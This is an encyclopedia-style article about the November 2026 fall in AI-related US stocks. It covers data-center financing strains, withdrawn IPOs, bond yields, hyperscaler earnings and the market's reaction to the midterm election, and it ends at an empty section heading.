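# The AI stock selloff of November 2026 after the US midterm elections

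## AI shares before November 2026 and the calendar of the month

In November 2026, shares in companies that investors expected to profit from artificial intelligence fell steeply on US stock exchanges. The Nasdaq Composite is an index of nearly all shares on the Nasdaq exchange, and technology companies make up most of its value. It had set records in early October, but on November 20 it closed below its level at the start of the year. That month the Democrats won the midterm elections, a result the press called the Blue Wave, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia resigned and then returned, and the AI developer Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time. Financing for data centers had already become scarcer in October, and some investors who had borrowed to buy AI shares had to sell them.

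### The AI trade

The "AI trade" was a bet, held by many investors at the same time, on shares expected to gain from AI. Chip makers such as Nvidia, Intel, Advanced Micro Devices (AMD) and Micron were central to it. It also included the largest cloud companies, known as hyperscalers, such as Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta. Other shares in the trade were those of neoclouds, newer companies that rent out AI chips and usually borrow heavily to buy them, and of firms that build and power data centers. Reuters' *Wall Street ends higher as battered AI stocks gain in volatile week* (2026) also counted Sandisk, Lumentum and Dell, which make storage, optical parts and servers respectively, among the beneficiaries.

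These companies were each other's customers. Axios' *Investors blink on the AI trade* (2026) described the main link between them, which was that chip makers sold the hyperscalers the parts for a huge build-out. A hyperscaler's capital spending (money put into long-lived assets, here mainly data centers and chips) becomes revenue for the chip maker. The same article reported that chip makers' shares had risen by double- and triple-digit percentages in the first half of the year.

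The buyer and seller of AI chips account for the same sale at different speeds. Suppose a hyperscaler buys $10 billion of chips that it expects to use for five years. The chip maker counts the full $10 billion as revenue on delivery. The hyperscaler records an asset and deducts $2 billion a year from its profit. Its free cash flow, the cash a business brings in less its capital spending, drops by the whole $10 billion when it pays. So while spending keeps growing, profits across the group look better than the buyers' cash position. If the hyperscaler cancels next year's order, the chip maker loses the revenue at once, and a neocloud that borrowed to meet the same expected demand still owes the interest.

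AI companies moved the whole market because of their size. The Nasdaq Composite and the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large US companies, both weight companies by market value (share price times number of shares). A 5% fall in a company worth $4 trillion moves the index a hundred times as far as a 5% fall in one worth $40 billion. Associated Press' *S&P 500 sinks 3.7% and the Nasdaq composite goes negative* (2026) attributes both Wall Street's big gains in 2026 and the slide that followed to AI stocks.

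### Why investors could call it a "no-brainer"

AI had helped to lift the S&P 500 by double digits three years in a row, according to Axios' *AI keeps powering and pressuring the Nasdaq* (2026). In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek cast doubt on the lead of American laboratories by releasing an open-source model that was better than investors had expected. President Trump's tariffs hit all shares that April. The market recovered from both scares, and by February 2026 Axios described a cycle of panicked selling and euphoric rallies that investors were getting used to. In April 2026 Lichtenberg's *The AI trade is over* reported that top Wall Street analysts thought the AI opportunity might be only starting.

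*“黑色7月”以“两连涨”收尾，“AI交易”见底了吗？*, an article by 鲍 for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, attributed the July 2026 selloff to leverage, or investing with borrowed money, which multiplies gains and losses. Situational Awareness, a hedge fund run by Leopold Aschenbrenner, had made large leveraged bets on AI. When those bets lost money, its lenders demanded more collateral, and the fund had to sell shares into a falling market. This cycle of losses and forced selling paused only when Citadel, one of the world's largest hedge funds, took over most of the fund's stock portfolio. The Nasdaq Composite lost about 3% in July, its worst month since March. A Goldman Sachs basket of volatile, fast-rising shares had its worst month since November 2000.

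Prices then rebounded, and over the last two trading days of July US chip shares made their largest two-day gain since June. The Philippine Star's *The big bounce* (2026) reported that Microsoft added nearly $450 billion to its market value in one day, the largest such gain by any company in Wall Street history. Amazon rose 15% after its cloud business reported revenue growth of 37%, the fastest in more than four years. Customers had already reserved most of the capacity that Amazon was adding for 2027. Those reservations are better evidence of demand for the new capacity than a rising share price.

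The Nasdaq closed at a record 27,122.09 on September 21. The Straits Times' *Nasdaq notches record-high close, AI optimism reignites and US Treasury yields retreat* (2026) credited the rise to AMD and other large AI companies; Intel rose 12.2% that day. Kiplinger's *Nasdaq Hits New Highs on AI Boom Optimism* reported further highs on October 5, and the index set another on October 6. At its October high it was up 18.7% for the year, and anyone who had bought during one of the earlier scares and kept their shares had a gain.

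Still, the lesson that every fall is a chance to buy came from a handful of episodes, all within one rising market. It also held only for investors who could wait, and Situational Awareness had given up most of its shares before the September record. The rise was also narrow. On October 6, when the S&P 500 and the Nasdaq both set records, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, which follows 30 large companies, was about 5% below its August peak, according to The Straits Times' *S&P 500, Nasdaq reach record closing highs as focus pivots to earnings* (2026). In the week to October 16, the S&P 500 and the Nasdaq fell the most in a week since late June. The Straits Times' *Nasdaq climbs as US chip and AI-linked stocks bounce back* (2026) attributed this to unease over the cost of AI and fear that higher interest rates would curb spending on data centers. Buyers then returned, and on October 27 dpa-AFX's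 *Nasdaq Moves Sharply Higher As Tech Stocks Extend Recovery* (2026) reported a second day of strong gains.

### The Wall Street Journal's account

The phrase "no-brainer" comes from a Wall Street Journal article, *The Month That Rocked the AI Trade and Rewired Wall Street* (2026), which Hindustan Times republished under license on November 16. The Journal claims that a frenetic stretch of trading halted an era in which buying AI shares had seemed to need no thought. It names two developments, a reversal on election night and a spy scandal at Nvidia.

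After the vote, Wall Street had one of its best days in more than a year on November 4, its worst since April 2025 on November 5, and a partial recovery on November 6 after a strong jobs report (Barrett, 2026, *What's really behind Wall Street's post-election whiplash*). The Nasdaq fell 5.5% on November 5, to 24,315 (The Next Web, November 2026, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months...*). *This was the week the AI trade cracked. So what's next?* (Nam and Ruwitch, 2026) reached much the same verdict as the Journal, ten days earlier. The Nasdaq fell again on November 13 on news from Nvidia, but gained for the week (Kiplinger, *Nasdaq Drops Friday on Nvidia Fallout But Ends the Week Up*).

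The article can cover trading only through Friday, November 13, because the reprint went online in India on the morning of November 16, when it was still Sunday evening in New York. A month counted back from that Friday starts in mid-October, after the first delayed share sales. The Nasdaq closed that day at 25,136.27, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close mixed* (2026). That was about 2,450 points below its October high but still up 8% on the year. It lost roughly another 2,500 points over the next five sessions, so about half of the fall came after the Journal had written its account, when the election and the first shock at Nvidia were already known.

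Brad Conger, chief investment officer of Hirtle & Co., attributed the selloff to excessive expectations rather than any single event. In Institutional Investor's *The AI Trade Has Lost Its Mania*, published on November 24, he argued that investors had been backing away since early October, when several data center and neocloud companies delayed or withdrew their initial public offerings. Investors moved from the riskiest companies into chip makers, and then into hyperscalers, until those fell too. The dates give his argument some support. Even after its jump on November 4, the Nasdaq was almost 7% below its October high, so part of the decline came before any votes were counted. However, a slow loss of confidence does not by itself explain why the index fell by more than 5% on each of two days.

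### How to measure a fall

Reports in late November gave very different figures for the same decline, depending on the starting date they used. On the evening of November 19, ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 11/19/2026* (2026) put the Nasdaq at 23,879.20, up 637.21 points for the year, which implies that it ended 2025 at 23,241.99. Institutional Investor reported a gain of as much as 18.7% in October and a loss of more than 2% for the year by November 20.

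It helps to set the end of 2025 at 100. The October high is then 118.7, and a loss of 2% for the year leaves the index at 98. The drop is 20.7 points, but the investor who bought at the top started from 118.7:

(118.7 − 98) ÷ 118.7 = 17.4%

To return to the top, the index has to make up the same 20.7 points from a lower base:

(118.7 − 98) ÷ 98 = 21.1%

A price that falls by a fraction *d* must rise by *d* ÷ (1 − *d*) to recover. It must rise 11.1% after a 10% loss and double after losing half its value. Adding the two yearly figures, 18.7 and 2, gives 20.7%, which overstates the fall because it measures the drop against the January level.

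The Nasdaq lost 1,261 points on November 20, according to Venema's *Nasdaq Dives 1,261 Points as Anthropic, AI Stocks Sink* (2026). That puts the index at about 22,618, down 2.7% on the year and 18% below an October high of roughly 27,590. The S&P 500 and the Dow that day joined the Nasdaq in a correction, a fall of at least 10% from a recent high. The S&P 500 lost 3.7% and had its worst week in more than 18 months, according to the Associated Press' *Nasdaq composite goes negative for the year* (2026). It was still up about 1% on the year.

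Leverage magnifies losses. An investor who puts in $100 and borrows another $100 loses about $35 when shares fall 17.4%, and still owes the whole loan. International Business Times' *Hedge Funds Slashed Jobs and Dumped Trades After Market's Thursday Rout* (2026) found that hedge funds were deleveraging, or selling to reduce such debts, on November 6. Leveraged ETFs, exchange-traded funds that aim to deliver a multiple of an index's daily return, can lose money even when the index ends where it began. If an index falls 10% one day and rises 11.1% the next, it recovers its loss, but a fund that doubles each day's move falls 20%, then rises 22.2%, and ends 2.2% down.

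### The calendar, October 5 to December 4

The lowest close in the calendar below was on November 20. On November 25, shares recovered most of a steep early loss, according to ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Wednesday 11/25/2026* (2026). Wall Street finished its best week in more than a year on November 27, according to KSL's *Stocks jump to close out an erratic week* (2026). The indexes rose again on the last day of the month, and Revell's *Stocks wrap up negative November on a positive note* (2026) put the Dow at 50,823.73. Even so, Reuters reported that the S&P 500 and the Nasdaq were on course for their worst November since 2008. The final entry comes from Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026).

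Subtracting the day's reported change in points from the reported close gives the previous session's close. Levels marked "about" are calculated from rounded figures. The fourth column compares each close with the October high of roughly 27,590.

| Date | Event | Nasdaq Composite close | Against October high | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early October | Firmus Grid, AirTrunk and SB Energy delay or withdraw IPOs | – | – | Institutional Investor |
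| October 5 | Nasdaq reaches new highs on optimism about AI | – | – | Kiplinger |
| October 6 | S&P 500 and Nasdaq close at records | – | – | The Straits Times |
| October 16 | Biggest weekly fall since late June ends | 26,140.04 | −5.2% | The Straits Times |
| October 19 | Chip and other AI shares bounce | 26,430.89 | −4.2% | The Straits Times |
| October 27 | Technology shares extend a recovery | – | – | dpa-AFX |
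| November 3 | Democrats win the midterm elections | – | – | Nam and Ruwitch |
| November 4 | One of the market's best days in more than a year | about 25,730 | −6.7% | Barrett; The Next Web |
| November 5 | Worst day since April 2025 | 24,315 | −11.9% | Barrett; The Next Web |
| November 6 | Shares recover in part; hedge funds cut borrowing | – | – | Barrett; International Business Times |
| November 12 | S&P 500 begins a run of six daily losses | 25,366.09 | −8.1% | Xinhua; ABC News |
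| November 13 | Technology shares fall on the Nvidia news | 25,136.27 | −8.9% | Xinhua; Kiplinger |
| November 16 | Reprint of the Journal's article appears | – | – | Hindustan Times |
| November 19 | Anthropic's new shares find strong demand; the market falls | 23,879.20 | −13.4% | ABC News |
| November 20 | Nasdaq loses 1,261 points and its gain for the year | about 22,618 | −18.0% | Venema |
| November 25 | Shares recover most of a steep early loss | about 23,585 | −14.5% | ABC News; Reuters |
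| November 27 | AI shares rise at the end of a strong week | 24,129.50 | −12.5% | Reuters; KSL |
| November 30 | Indexes gain on the last day of a losing month | – | – | Revell |
| December 3 | Senators question Nvidia's chief executive about suspected diversion of its chips | 24,773.02 | −10.2% | Xinhua |
| December 4 | Nvidia falls 7.81%; media report OpenAI revenue below target | 24,186.78 | −12.3% | Xinhua |

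At the close on December 4 the Nasdaq was again about 4% up on the year. It would have had to rise another 14% to reach its October high.

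## Delayed share sales, dearer borrowing and weak results in October

In October, the last full month before the November 3 elections, the Nasdaq Composite fell about 5.2%, its worst month since March 2025. The Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, which tracks chip makers, fell more than 15%, according to Remsburg (2026) in *The AI Selloff Meets Election Day*. Companies that needed outside funding to build data centers ran into trouble first. By the end of the month, investors were also selling shares of Alphabet and Amazon, which had long paid for their data centers from their own profits.

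### How companies paid for data centers

In the early years of the boom, hyperscalers built mostly with cash from their existing businesses. *The AI crash is what the revolution needs* (Croucher, 2026) reports that the European Central Bank found free cash flow had turned negative during 2026 for most US hyperscalers, and that debt increasingly filled the gap. The bank cited forecasts that the biggest US technology companies could spend a total of about $5.5 trillion by 2030.

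Some of the debt is ordinary bonds, which a company sells to many investors at once. The company pays a fixed rate of interest, the coupon, until it repays the principal. The bank MUFG counted nearly $200 billion of public bond sales in 2025 by technology companies with good credit ratings, according to 凤凰网's *现金奶牛变负债大户* (2026), a Chinese news report.

Companies also used private credit, loans that investment funds make directly. In October 2025 Meta and the private lender Blue Owl set up a $27 billion joint venture to build a data center in Louisiana. The venture owns the building, and Meta rents it four years at a time so that rating agencies do not count the rent as long-term debt. None of the $27 billion appears on Meta's balance sheet. Meta's auditor, Ernst & Young, flagged that treatment as a critical matter with a high risk of misjudgment, 凤凰网 reported.

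The last source was share sales. Even Alphabet raised $85 billion this way in June 2026, and late that month its shares were 15% below their May peak, according to Advisor Perspectives (2026). Neoclouds and young data center developers needed shareholders more, because they had little profit to spend and lenders want someone else to take the first losses.

Trouble in one of these sources therefore spreads to the others. Suppose a neocloud plans a $10 billion data center and expects to earn $1.2 billion a year from it before interest. If it sells $3 billion of shares and borrows $7 billion at 10%, it owes $700 million a year in interest and has $500 million left. If investors will buy only $1 billion of shares, the company has to borrow $9 billion, and lenders, who carry more of the risk, ask for 15%. Interest then comes to $1.35 billion a year, $150 million more than the data center earns.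 The neocloud has to shrink the project or drop it, and a chip maker loses an order. A hyperscaler that had planned to rent the space must do without it or build its own, probably with more debt.

### SB Energy, Firmus and AirTrunk

Institutional Investor placed three IPO setbacks in early October, but one of them, SB Energy's, came earlier. Reuters' *SoftBank-backed SB Energy files for U.S. IPO as AI turbocharges infrastructure demand* (2026) reported that the data center developer, controlled by the Japanese group SoftBank, filed for its IPO on September 1. Its revenue had grown 66.4% in the first half of the year. It planned to build the world's largest data center in Ohio and lease all of it to OpenAI, and it expected $439 billion of revenue over about 20 years, starting in 2028.

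However, SB Energy had never operated a data center. Its banks could not find enough buyers at a valuation of $50 billion or more, according to New York Times reporting relayed by 卜 in *全球最大数据中心融资遇阻*. Its backers had also become more careful. Nvidia cut its planned support for the project from up to $250 billion to a $105 billion guarantee, which would protect lenders if the assets turned out to be worth less than planned. It also halved its planned purchase of SB Energy shares to $1.5 billion.

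News of the delay came out on September 21, the day the Nasdaq closed at a record high. The nuclear company Holtec had also put off its listing, citing uncertainty about data center development as the main reason. Yet SoftBank's own junk bonds, which pay more because the risk of default is higher, seemed to be selling well that same week, according to *AI-related IPOs postponed as investors grow cautious* (Goswami, 2026). Investors were then still willing to lend to SoftBank for its investment in OpenAI, but they would not buy shares in its unproven developer, SB Energy, at the asking price. A month later SB Energy was considering waiting until December or the following year, according to The Information's *SB Energy Considers Waiting Until December or Later for an IPO*.

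Firmus, an Australian company backed by Nvidia, withdrew a $5 billion IPO on October 8. The planned price of A$11 a share valued it at $30.6 billion, nearly three times the $10.5 billion valuation at which it had raised money in early August. It had two sites online and five more in early development, according to *Australian Nvidia-backed AI data centre operator Firmus scraps $5 billion IPO* (Murdoch and Chen, 2026). Firmus had to lower the price by as much as 25% while its banks were collecting orders, according to *黑石AirTrunk推迟15亿美元REIT IPO* (杨). A 25% cut would still have valued the company at about $23 billion, more than double the August figure. Jun Bei Liu of the Australian fund manager Ten Cap thought it was worth less than A$10 billion, or roughly $7 billion. Firmus said the terms did not reflect the strength of its business and turned to private investors.

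AirTrunk, owned by the investment firm Blackstone, should have been easier to sell because its data centers already operate and hyperscalers rent them. It wanted to place some of them in a Singapore real estate investment trust, a company that owns property and passes most of the rent on to shareholders, and to raise about $1.5 billion by selling shares in the trust. The Business Times' *Blackstone-backed AirTrunk delays Singapore Reit IPO amid AI stock sell-off, sources say* (2026) reported on October 13 that AirTrunk had delayed the sale.

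Interest rates explain this failure better than doubts about AI do. AirTrunk had considered raising the trust's yield, its yearly payout divided by its share price, from 5.5% to about 6%. With an unchanged payout, that means a lower price:

1 − 5.5 ÷ 6 = 8.3%

The discount was too small. A 10-year US government bond yielded 5.22% on October 13, so buyers of the trust would have earned only 0.78 percentage points more for taking on currency risk, construction risk and dependence on a few tenants. Even an investor who fully believed in the demand for AI could sensibly have turned the offer down.

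The Philippine data center company Vitro also postponed its listing to 2027, one of three such setbacks 杨 counted in the Asia-Pacific region in about a week. Before the end of summer, data center companies had seemed likely to account for about a third of all new US share sales in the rest of 2026, according to 卜. By late November, investors had largely shut neoclouds out of the IPO market, Institutional Investor reported.

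### What CoreWeave and Meta had to pay

CoreWeave, a US neocloud, had $35.6 billion of debt at the end of June. Bonds it issued that month at a yield of 9.675% were yielding about 15% in the week to October 16, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny* (2026). The yield on its bond due in October 2031 briefly passed 16%, and its shares lost more than a quarter of their value in five trading days, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yield Briefly Tops 16% as Earnings Week Begins* (2026). *AI tremors felt in corporate bond market* (Phillips and Peck, 2026) described the company as something of an early warning for the whole AI trade.

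A bond's yield rises when its price falls. Consider a bond with a face value of $100, a coupon of 9.675% and five years left. A buyer who wants 15% a year adds up what the coupons and the final repayment are worth today:

9.675 × (1 − 1.15⁻⁵) ÷ 0.15 + 100 ÷ 1.15⁵ ≈ 32.4 + 49.7 = $82.1

Existing bondholders bear that loss of about 18%. CoreWeave keeps paying them the old coupon, but its next loan would be more expensive. Borrowing another $10 billion would cost $967.5 million a year in interest at 9.675% and $1.5 billion at 15%.

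Borrowing costs had risen for everyone, but CoreWeave's had risen far more. The average junk bond yielded 8.41% on October 14, an 18-month high, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave’s High-Yield Bond Yield Reaches 15% as Borrowing Costs Rise* (2026). CoreWeave's bonds yielded 6.6 points more. Other lenders to AI projects had lost money too. By September, an $18 billion loan for Project Jupiter, a data center Oracle is developing in New Mexico for OpenAI, was trading at 89 to 91 cents on the dollar, 卜 reported.

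Meta could still borrow as much as it wanted, though borrowing was expensive. It sold $15 billion of bonds on November 3 and €9 billion the next day. These sales came too late to have caused any of October's losses. The table compares the coupons on Meta's bonds with other borrowers' yields.

| Investment | Date | Yearly yield or coupon | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-year US government bond | October 13 | 5.22% | 杨 |
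| AirTrunk trust, at the improved terms | October | about 6% | 杨 |
| Average junk bond | October 14 | 8.41% | EconoTimes |
| CoreWeave bonds at issue | June | 9.675% | EconoTimes |
| The same CoreWeave bonds | Week to October 16 | about 15% | EconoTimes |
| Meta, dollar notes due 2031 | November 3 | 5.85% | Reuters |
| Meta, dollar notes due 2033 | November 3 | 6.25% | Reuters |
| Meta, euro notes due 2031 | November 4 | 4.30% | Rijo |
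| Meta, euro notes due 2065 | November 4 | 6.40% | Rijo |

Meta's dollar notes paid about as much as AirTrunk's trust, even though Meta has one of the best credit ratings in the industry. Reuters' *Meta raises $15 billion in five-part US bond sale* (2026) reported that the company had $83.67 billion of debt at the end of September and planned capital spending of $135 billion to $145 billion for the year. Days earlier, Meta had expanded plans for a share sale that could raise up to $97.5 billion.

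Rijo (2026) calculates in *Meta borrows €9bn in euros, at up to 6.4% until 2065* that the euro notes add €478.75 million a year to Meta's interest bill. About three weeks before the sale closed, Meta's finance chief had told analysts that it had no specific financing plans to announce. Investors placed €53 billion of orders for the notes. The previous record for orders in a company's bond sale in Europe was €31 billion, set by the brewer AB InBev in 2016, according to 정 (2026) in *메타, 미·유럽서 잇따라 회사채 발행⋯34조원 조달*.

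High yields attracted many of those orders, so the record is weak evidence of confidence in Meta's spending. Ehsan (2026), in *Meta Paid 1.4 Times What Alphabet Did to Borrow in Euros*, found that buyers charged Meta clearly more than they charged its closest rival. The rating agency S&P kept Meta's rating but changed the company's outlook from stable to negative because AI spending might weaken Meta's cash flow.

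High interest rates in general may account for more of Meta's borrowing cost than doubts about Meta do. DoNews' *Meta发行150亿美元优先票据，AI融资成本上升* (2026), a bulletin written by an AI model, gives yields of up to 7.5% on the dollar notes and a premium of 2.2 points over US government bonds on the 30-year notes. If those figures are right and the longest notes had the highest yield, the government's borrowing rate made up about 5.3 of the 7.5 points. The early price talk was a premium of about 2.5 points, according to 凤凰网, so demand for the notes saved Meta some money.

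### Results in the last week of October

Investors had worried several times in 2026 about AI companies with heavy debts, and each time the largest companies had calmed them by reporting high profits. *The Week the Cracks in the AI Trade Grew Deeper* (Lang and Uberti, 2026), a Wall Street Journal article of October 30, described how the largest companies failed to calm investors in the last week of October.

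Growth slowed in Alphabet's search advertising business, whose profits help pay for the company's data centers. The slowdown was partly due to queries in "AI mode", in which Google answers a question with generated text. It disappointed investors, and Alphabet's shares fell 13% on Thursday, October 29, their worst day on record. The company lost nearly $500 billion of market value.

Amazon reported that evening, and its revenue was below analysts' estimates. Its cloud business, AWS, grew 39% to $46 billion, its fastest pace in about five years. Slightly slower cloud growth had sent the shares up sharply in July, but on October 30 they fell as investors focused on Amazon's cash. Capital spending was $77.3 billion in the quarter, up from $35 billion a year earlier, and free cash flow over the past 12 months was negative by more than $42 billion, a record. Some of the weakness came from Amazon's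 decision to move its Prime Day sale into the second quarter, which took about 8.5 points off advertising growth in the third. The company was also in no danger of missing a payment, with earnings of about 16 times its interest costs, according to Luke Lango, an analyst whom Remsburg quotes.

Intel forecast fourth-quarter revenue of $15 billion to $16 billion. The middle of that range is about 9% below the roughly $17 billion analysts had expected. Its shares fell 29% on October 30, also a record. Chief executive Lip-Bu Tan said customers were signaling a slowdown in personal computers because of the price and supply of memory chips. The AI boom had driven those prices up, so AI demand was hurting Intel, and the company's fall, the worst of the week, is poor evidence that this demand was fading. Other chip makers' shares fell anyway. The Philadelphia index lost more than 7% that day, and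 the Nasdaq lost 2.9%.

Meta's free cash flow for the third quarter was −$2.12 billion, 정 reported, and by the end of October its shares were more than 20% below their high, as were Alphabet's. Lango roughly estimated that each new dollar of AI spending earns about 19% a year for Microsoft, 12% for Alphabet, 9% to 10% for Amazon and 8% for Meta. He put the cost of the money at 9% to 10%, so by his figures Meta was losing money on its newest spending and Amazon was roughly breaking even. He said this was because Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet rent much of their computing power to others, while Meta uses its own. He was recommending the shares to subscribers at the time, yet his figures for Amazon and Meta are unflattering.

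### Conger's sequence and the price dates

According to Brad Conger, investors gradually retreated from data center builders to chip makers, then to hyperscalers, and gave up on those too in the week of November 16. The first large setbacks came in roughly that order. Firmus withdrew its IPO on October 8, chip makers led a rout in Asian shares on October 13, and Alphabet had its record loss on October 29.

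But investors treated chip makers as a safe choice for three trading days at most. Chip makers' shares fell on the day AirTrunk's delay became public, in the same week that CoreWeave lost a quarter of its value. That day Hock Tan, chief executive of the chip maker Broadcom, warned at a conference in Singapore that financing might replace parts shortages as the industry's main bottleneck. Joshua Meyers, an analyst at JPMorgan, called the remark the most direct cause of the day's fall in technology shares, according to 杨. If he was right, investors sold chip makers because the companies' customers might run out of money, and worries about financing affected chip shares much faster than a gradual search for safety would have.

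The timing of the move from chip makers to hyperscalers is also a problem, because investors were already separating companies that sell equipment for data centers from those that could save money by building fewer on September 14, a week before the news about SB Energy and more than three weeks before Firmus gave up. *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that Nvidia fell more than 3% that day while Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet rose. The order was reversed at the end of October, when Alphabet's record loss came on Thursday and the chip makers' 7% drop followed on Friday.

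Conger may still be right about what his own clients and colleagues did, because share prices do not show who sold or what they bought next. As an account of the market, his description fits the builders' early trouble better than the two later steps.

### Signs that demand was still growing

Conger also said that nothing fundamental in the case for AI spending had changed. Strong demand was good evidence for this view, though CoreWeave's 15% yield is hard to reconcile with it. Lang and Uberti reported that Anthropic's IPO filing showed soaring revenue and briefly lifted technology shares at the start of the week in which Alphabet and Amazon disappointed investors. Microsoft, Amazon and Google together had about $1.8 trillion of unfulfilled cloud contracts.

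Paul O'Brien, a trustee of the $14 billion Wyoming Retirement System, pointed to rising rents for old AI chips. A data center's owner needs several years of income from its chips to recover their cost. If newer chips quickly made old ones worthless, rents for the old ones should be falling.

Conger saw a different price going the other way. AI developers charge by the token, a small piece of text that a model reads or writes, and he said token prices had come down considerably since June. To him this suggested that customers would not buy unlimited amounts at any price. Neither man gave figures, and both can be right, because a chip's earnings depend on volume too:

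revenue per chip-hour = price per token × tokens per chip-hour

If the price of a token halves while better software triples the number of tokens a chip can produce in an hour, the chip earns 50% more per hour. Cheaper tokens would then help customers without hurting the chip's owner. But if the number of tokens less than doubles, the owner earns less, and high chip rents cannot last.

Even when demand is strong, companies also have to pay for construction before they earn any income from it. SB Energy could not sell its shares despite its $439 billion contract, because the income would start only in 2028 and would all come from OpenAI. Lango thought the October fall was a chance to buy, but his main worry was also 2028. By then he expected hyperscalers' spending to grow more slowly, which would leave their suppliers more dependent on customers that have trouble borrowing.

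## The election-night reversal and the vote on data centers

Americans voted for a new Congress, and in many states for a governor, on Tuesday, November 3, two trading days after Intel's record loss. As early results came in, traders sold contracts on US share indexes, and those on technology shares fell most. Reports from the night indicate that the losses turned into gains between 10:12 p.m. and 3:51 a.m. New York time. A Wall Street Journal article republished by Hindustan Times lists an "election-night U-turn" among the month's plotlines. On November 4 the main indexes rose, but shares of many companies that build, equip and power data centers fell.

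### The size of the Democratic victory

The Democrats won both chambers of Congress. By December 4, with two House races still open, they had 260 of the 435 seats, at least 87 more than the Republicans. Lee (2026), in *Democrats Have Secured the Largest House Majority in More Than 30 Years*, reported that no party had won a House majority this large since 1990. In the Senate, the Democrats flipped nine Republican seats, the most in almost 70 years, according to the Associated Press's *Democrats flipped 9 US Senate seats* (2026). The ninth was Alaska, where the Democrat had 50.1% of the vote, and it gave the party 56 of the 100 seats, according to Talking Points Memo's *Democrats Get to 56 in the Senate* (2026).

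Investors knew only part of this on election night. Scripps News' *Democrats win control of U.S. Senate, reclaiming majority from Republicans* (2026), which first went online at 11:36 p.m., reported a Democratic majority of at least 51 to 49.

Wall Street had considered a Democratic sweep, but probably not one of this size. Late on the Monday before the vote, the market strategist Ed Yardeni wrote that a blue wave could be a "cold shower for stocks", and that he would treat a large selloff as a chance to buy. Remsburg asked the same day whether the elections would worsen a brutal week for AI shares. The Cook Political Report had named seven states with close Senate contests, according to News From The States' *Democrats score control of US Senate in stunning midterm victory* (2026). South Carolina was not one of them, and a Democrat had won there by 10:12 p.m.

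### The night in index futures

An index future is a contract whose value depends on the level of a share index at a later date. It trades through most of the night, when the stock exchange is shut, so its price is the first to reflect evening news. Most Nasdaq futures follow the Nasdaq-100, an index of 100 large companies, rather than the broader Nasdaq Composite.

Traders began selling before anyone knew who would control the Senate. Reuters had published *US stock futures dip as investors await midterm election results* (2026) by 9:30 p.m., and by 10:12 p.m. Nasdaq futures were down about 2%. Ma (2026), in *Stock futures plunge as blue tsunami hits red states*, linked the fall to the prospect of two years of partisan conflict and noted that Democrats were leading the races for governor in Texas and Ohio, two states with much data center construction. Dow futures fell only about a third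 as much as Nasdaq futures, which fits a worry about AI better than a worry about government in general.

EconoTimes' *U.S. Futures Rise After Earlier Losses as Democrats Win Control of Congress* (2026) reported the night's lowest prices and first gains. Nasdaq-100 futures, trading at about 28,300, rose roughly 700 points between the low and 3:51 a.m. Morningstar's *Stock Futures Turn Higher, Treasurys Strengthen After Democratic Sweep* (2026) confirmed the reversal half an hour later. The gains grew before the opening, according to Associated Press' *U.S. stocks rally as Wall Street tries to sort winners from losers* (2026), and into the afternoon, according to PBS News' *U.S. stocks surge, and the Dow soars 1,500 points* (2026).

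The Dow rose 1,569 points on November 4 to close at 53,356, its biggest gain after a midterm election since 1982, according to Kiplinger's *Dow Rallies 1,569 Points on Midterm Relief*. The S&P 500 closed at 7,688 and the Nasdaq Composite at 25,736. Ehsan (2026) noted in *The Dow Just Jumped 1,569 Points for Its Best Post-Midterm Day* that none of the major indexes set a record.

| New York time | Dow | S&P 500 | Nasdaq | Source |
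|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:12 p.m., November 3 (futures) | −0.73% | −1.12% | −2.07% | Ma |
| Lowest overnight (futures) | – | −1.4% | −2.4% | EconoTimes |
| 3:51 a.m., November 4 (futures) | +0.4% | +0.15% | +0.14% | EconoTimes |
| 4:24 a.m. (futures) | +0.3% | +0.2% | +0.2% | Morningstar |
| Before the opening (futures) | +1.4% | +1.0% | +0.54% | Associated Press |
| 2:06 p.m. (shares) | +2.9% | +1.8% | +1.9% | PBS News |
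| Close (shares) | +3.0% | +1.6% | +1.4% | Kiplinger |

Nannette Hechler-Fayd'herbe, head of investment strategy at the bank Lombard Odier, called the first reaction a reflex and thought prices recovered because a Congress opposed to the president would keep both parties in check. Investors commonly prefer divided government for that reason, but a narrow Democratic win would also have divided the government. A landslide also produced a result that nobody could seriously dispute. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Midterms Rattled AI Stocks* (2026), the investor and economist Rebecca Patterson explained that some investors had prepared for days or weeks of contested counts, as in 2000 and 2020, and undid those positions once the outcome was clear. Her explanation fits the order of events better, since futures recovered as the scale of the victory emerged.

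Cheaper oil helped shares only later in the day. All three stock futures had already turned positive by 4:24 a.m., when Brent crude, the international benchmark, was slightly up at about $104 a barrel. Brent fell nearly 9% during the day, apparently because investors expected a Democratic Congress to push for an end to the war with Iran. The yield on the 10-year US government bond slipped to 4.888%, which also helped shares.

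### Which shares fell on November 4

Some companies' shares moved in line with their political ties that day. Trump Media, which runs the president's social network, fell 24.5%. Elon Musk had put hundreds of millions of dollars into Republican campaigns, and his company SpaceX fell 3.8%. Shares of solar companies rose.

CoreWeave lost 9.9%, and the data center operator Applied Digital lost 6.7%. Investors had also bought shares in power producers because they sell electricity to data centers, and those shares did worse. *What the Democrats' Sweep Means for the AI Trade* (Remsburg, 2026) reported that on Wednesday morning Constellation Energy was down more than 9%, Vistra 15%, and Comfort Systems USA, which installs cooling and electrical systems, more than 17%. Nvidia fell 3.2%, one of only three of the 30 Dow stocks to decline.

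Chip shares reversed in the opposite direction. Before the market opened, AMD was up more than 7% after reporting good results, and Joachim Klement, a strategist at Panmure Liberum, noted that chip shares were rallying despite worries about a Democratic Congress. By the close, AMD's gain had shrunk to 1%, and a fund holding a range of chip stocks was down 2.8%.

Yet some of the biggest builders of data centers rose: Microsoft by 6.7%, Amazon by 6.1% and Alphabet by 3.2%. Investors may have reasoned that obstacles to building would save these companies cash, as they may have on September 14, when Nvidia fell and hyperscalers rose. Hyperscalers also own many finished data centers, which become more valuable if competitors cannot add new ones. But Apple, which builds far less, rose 5.3%, so part of the hyperscalers' gain was ordinary relief about the election.

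### The local ballot measures

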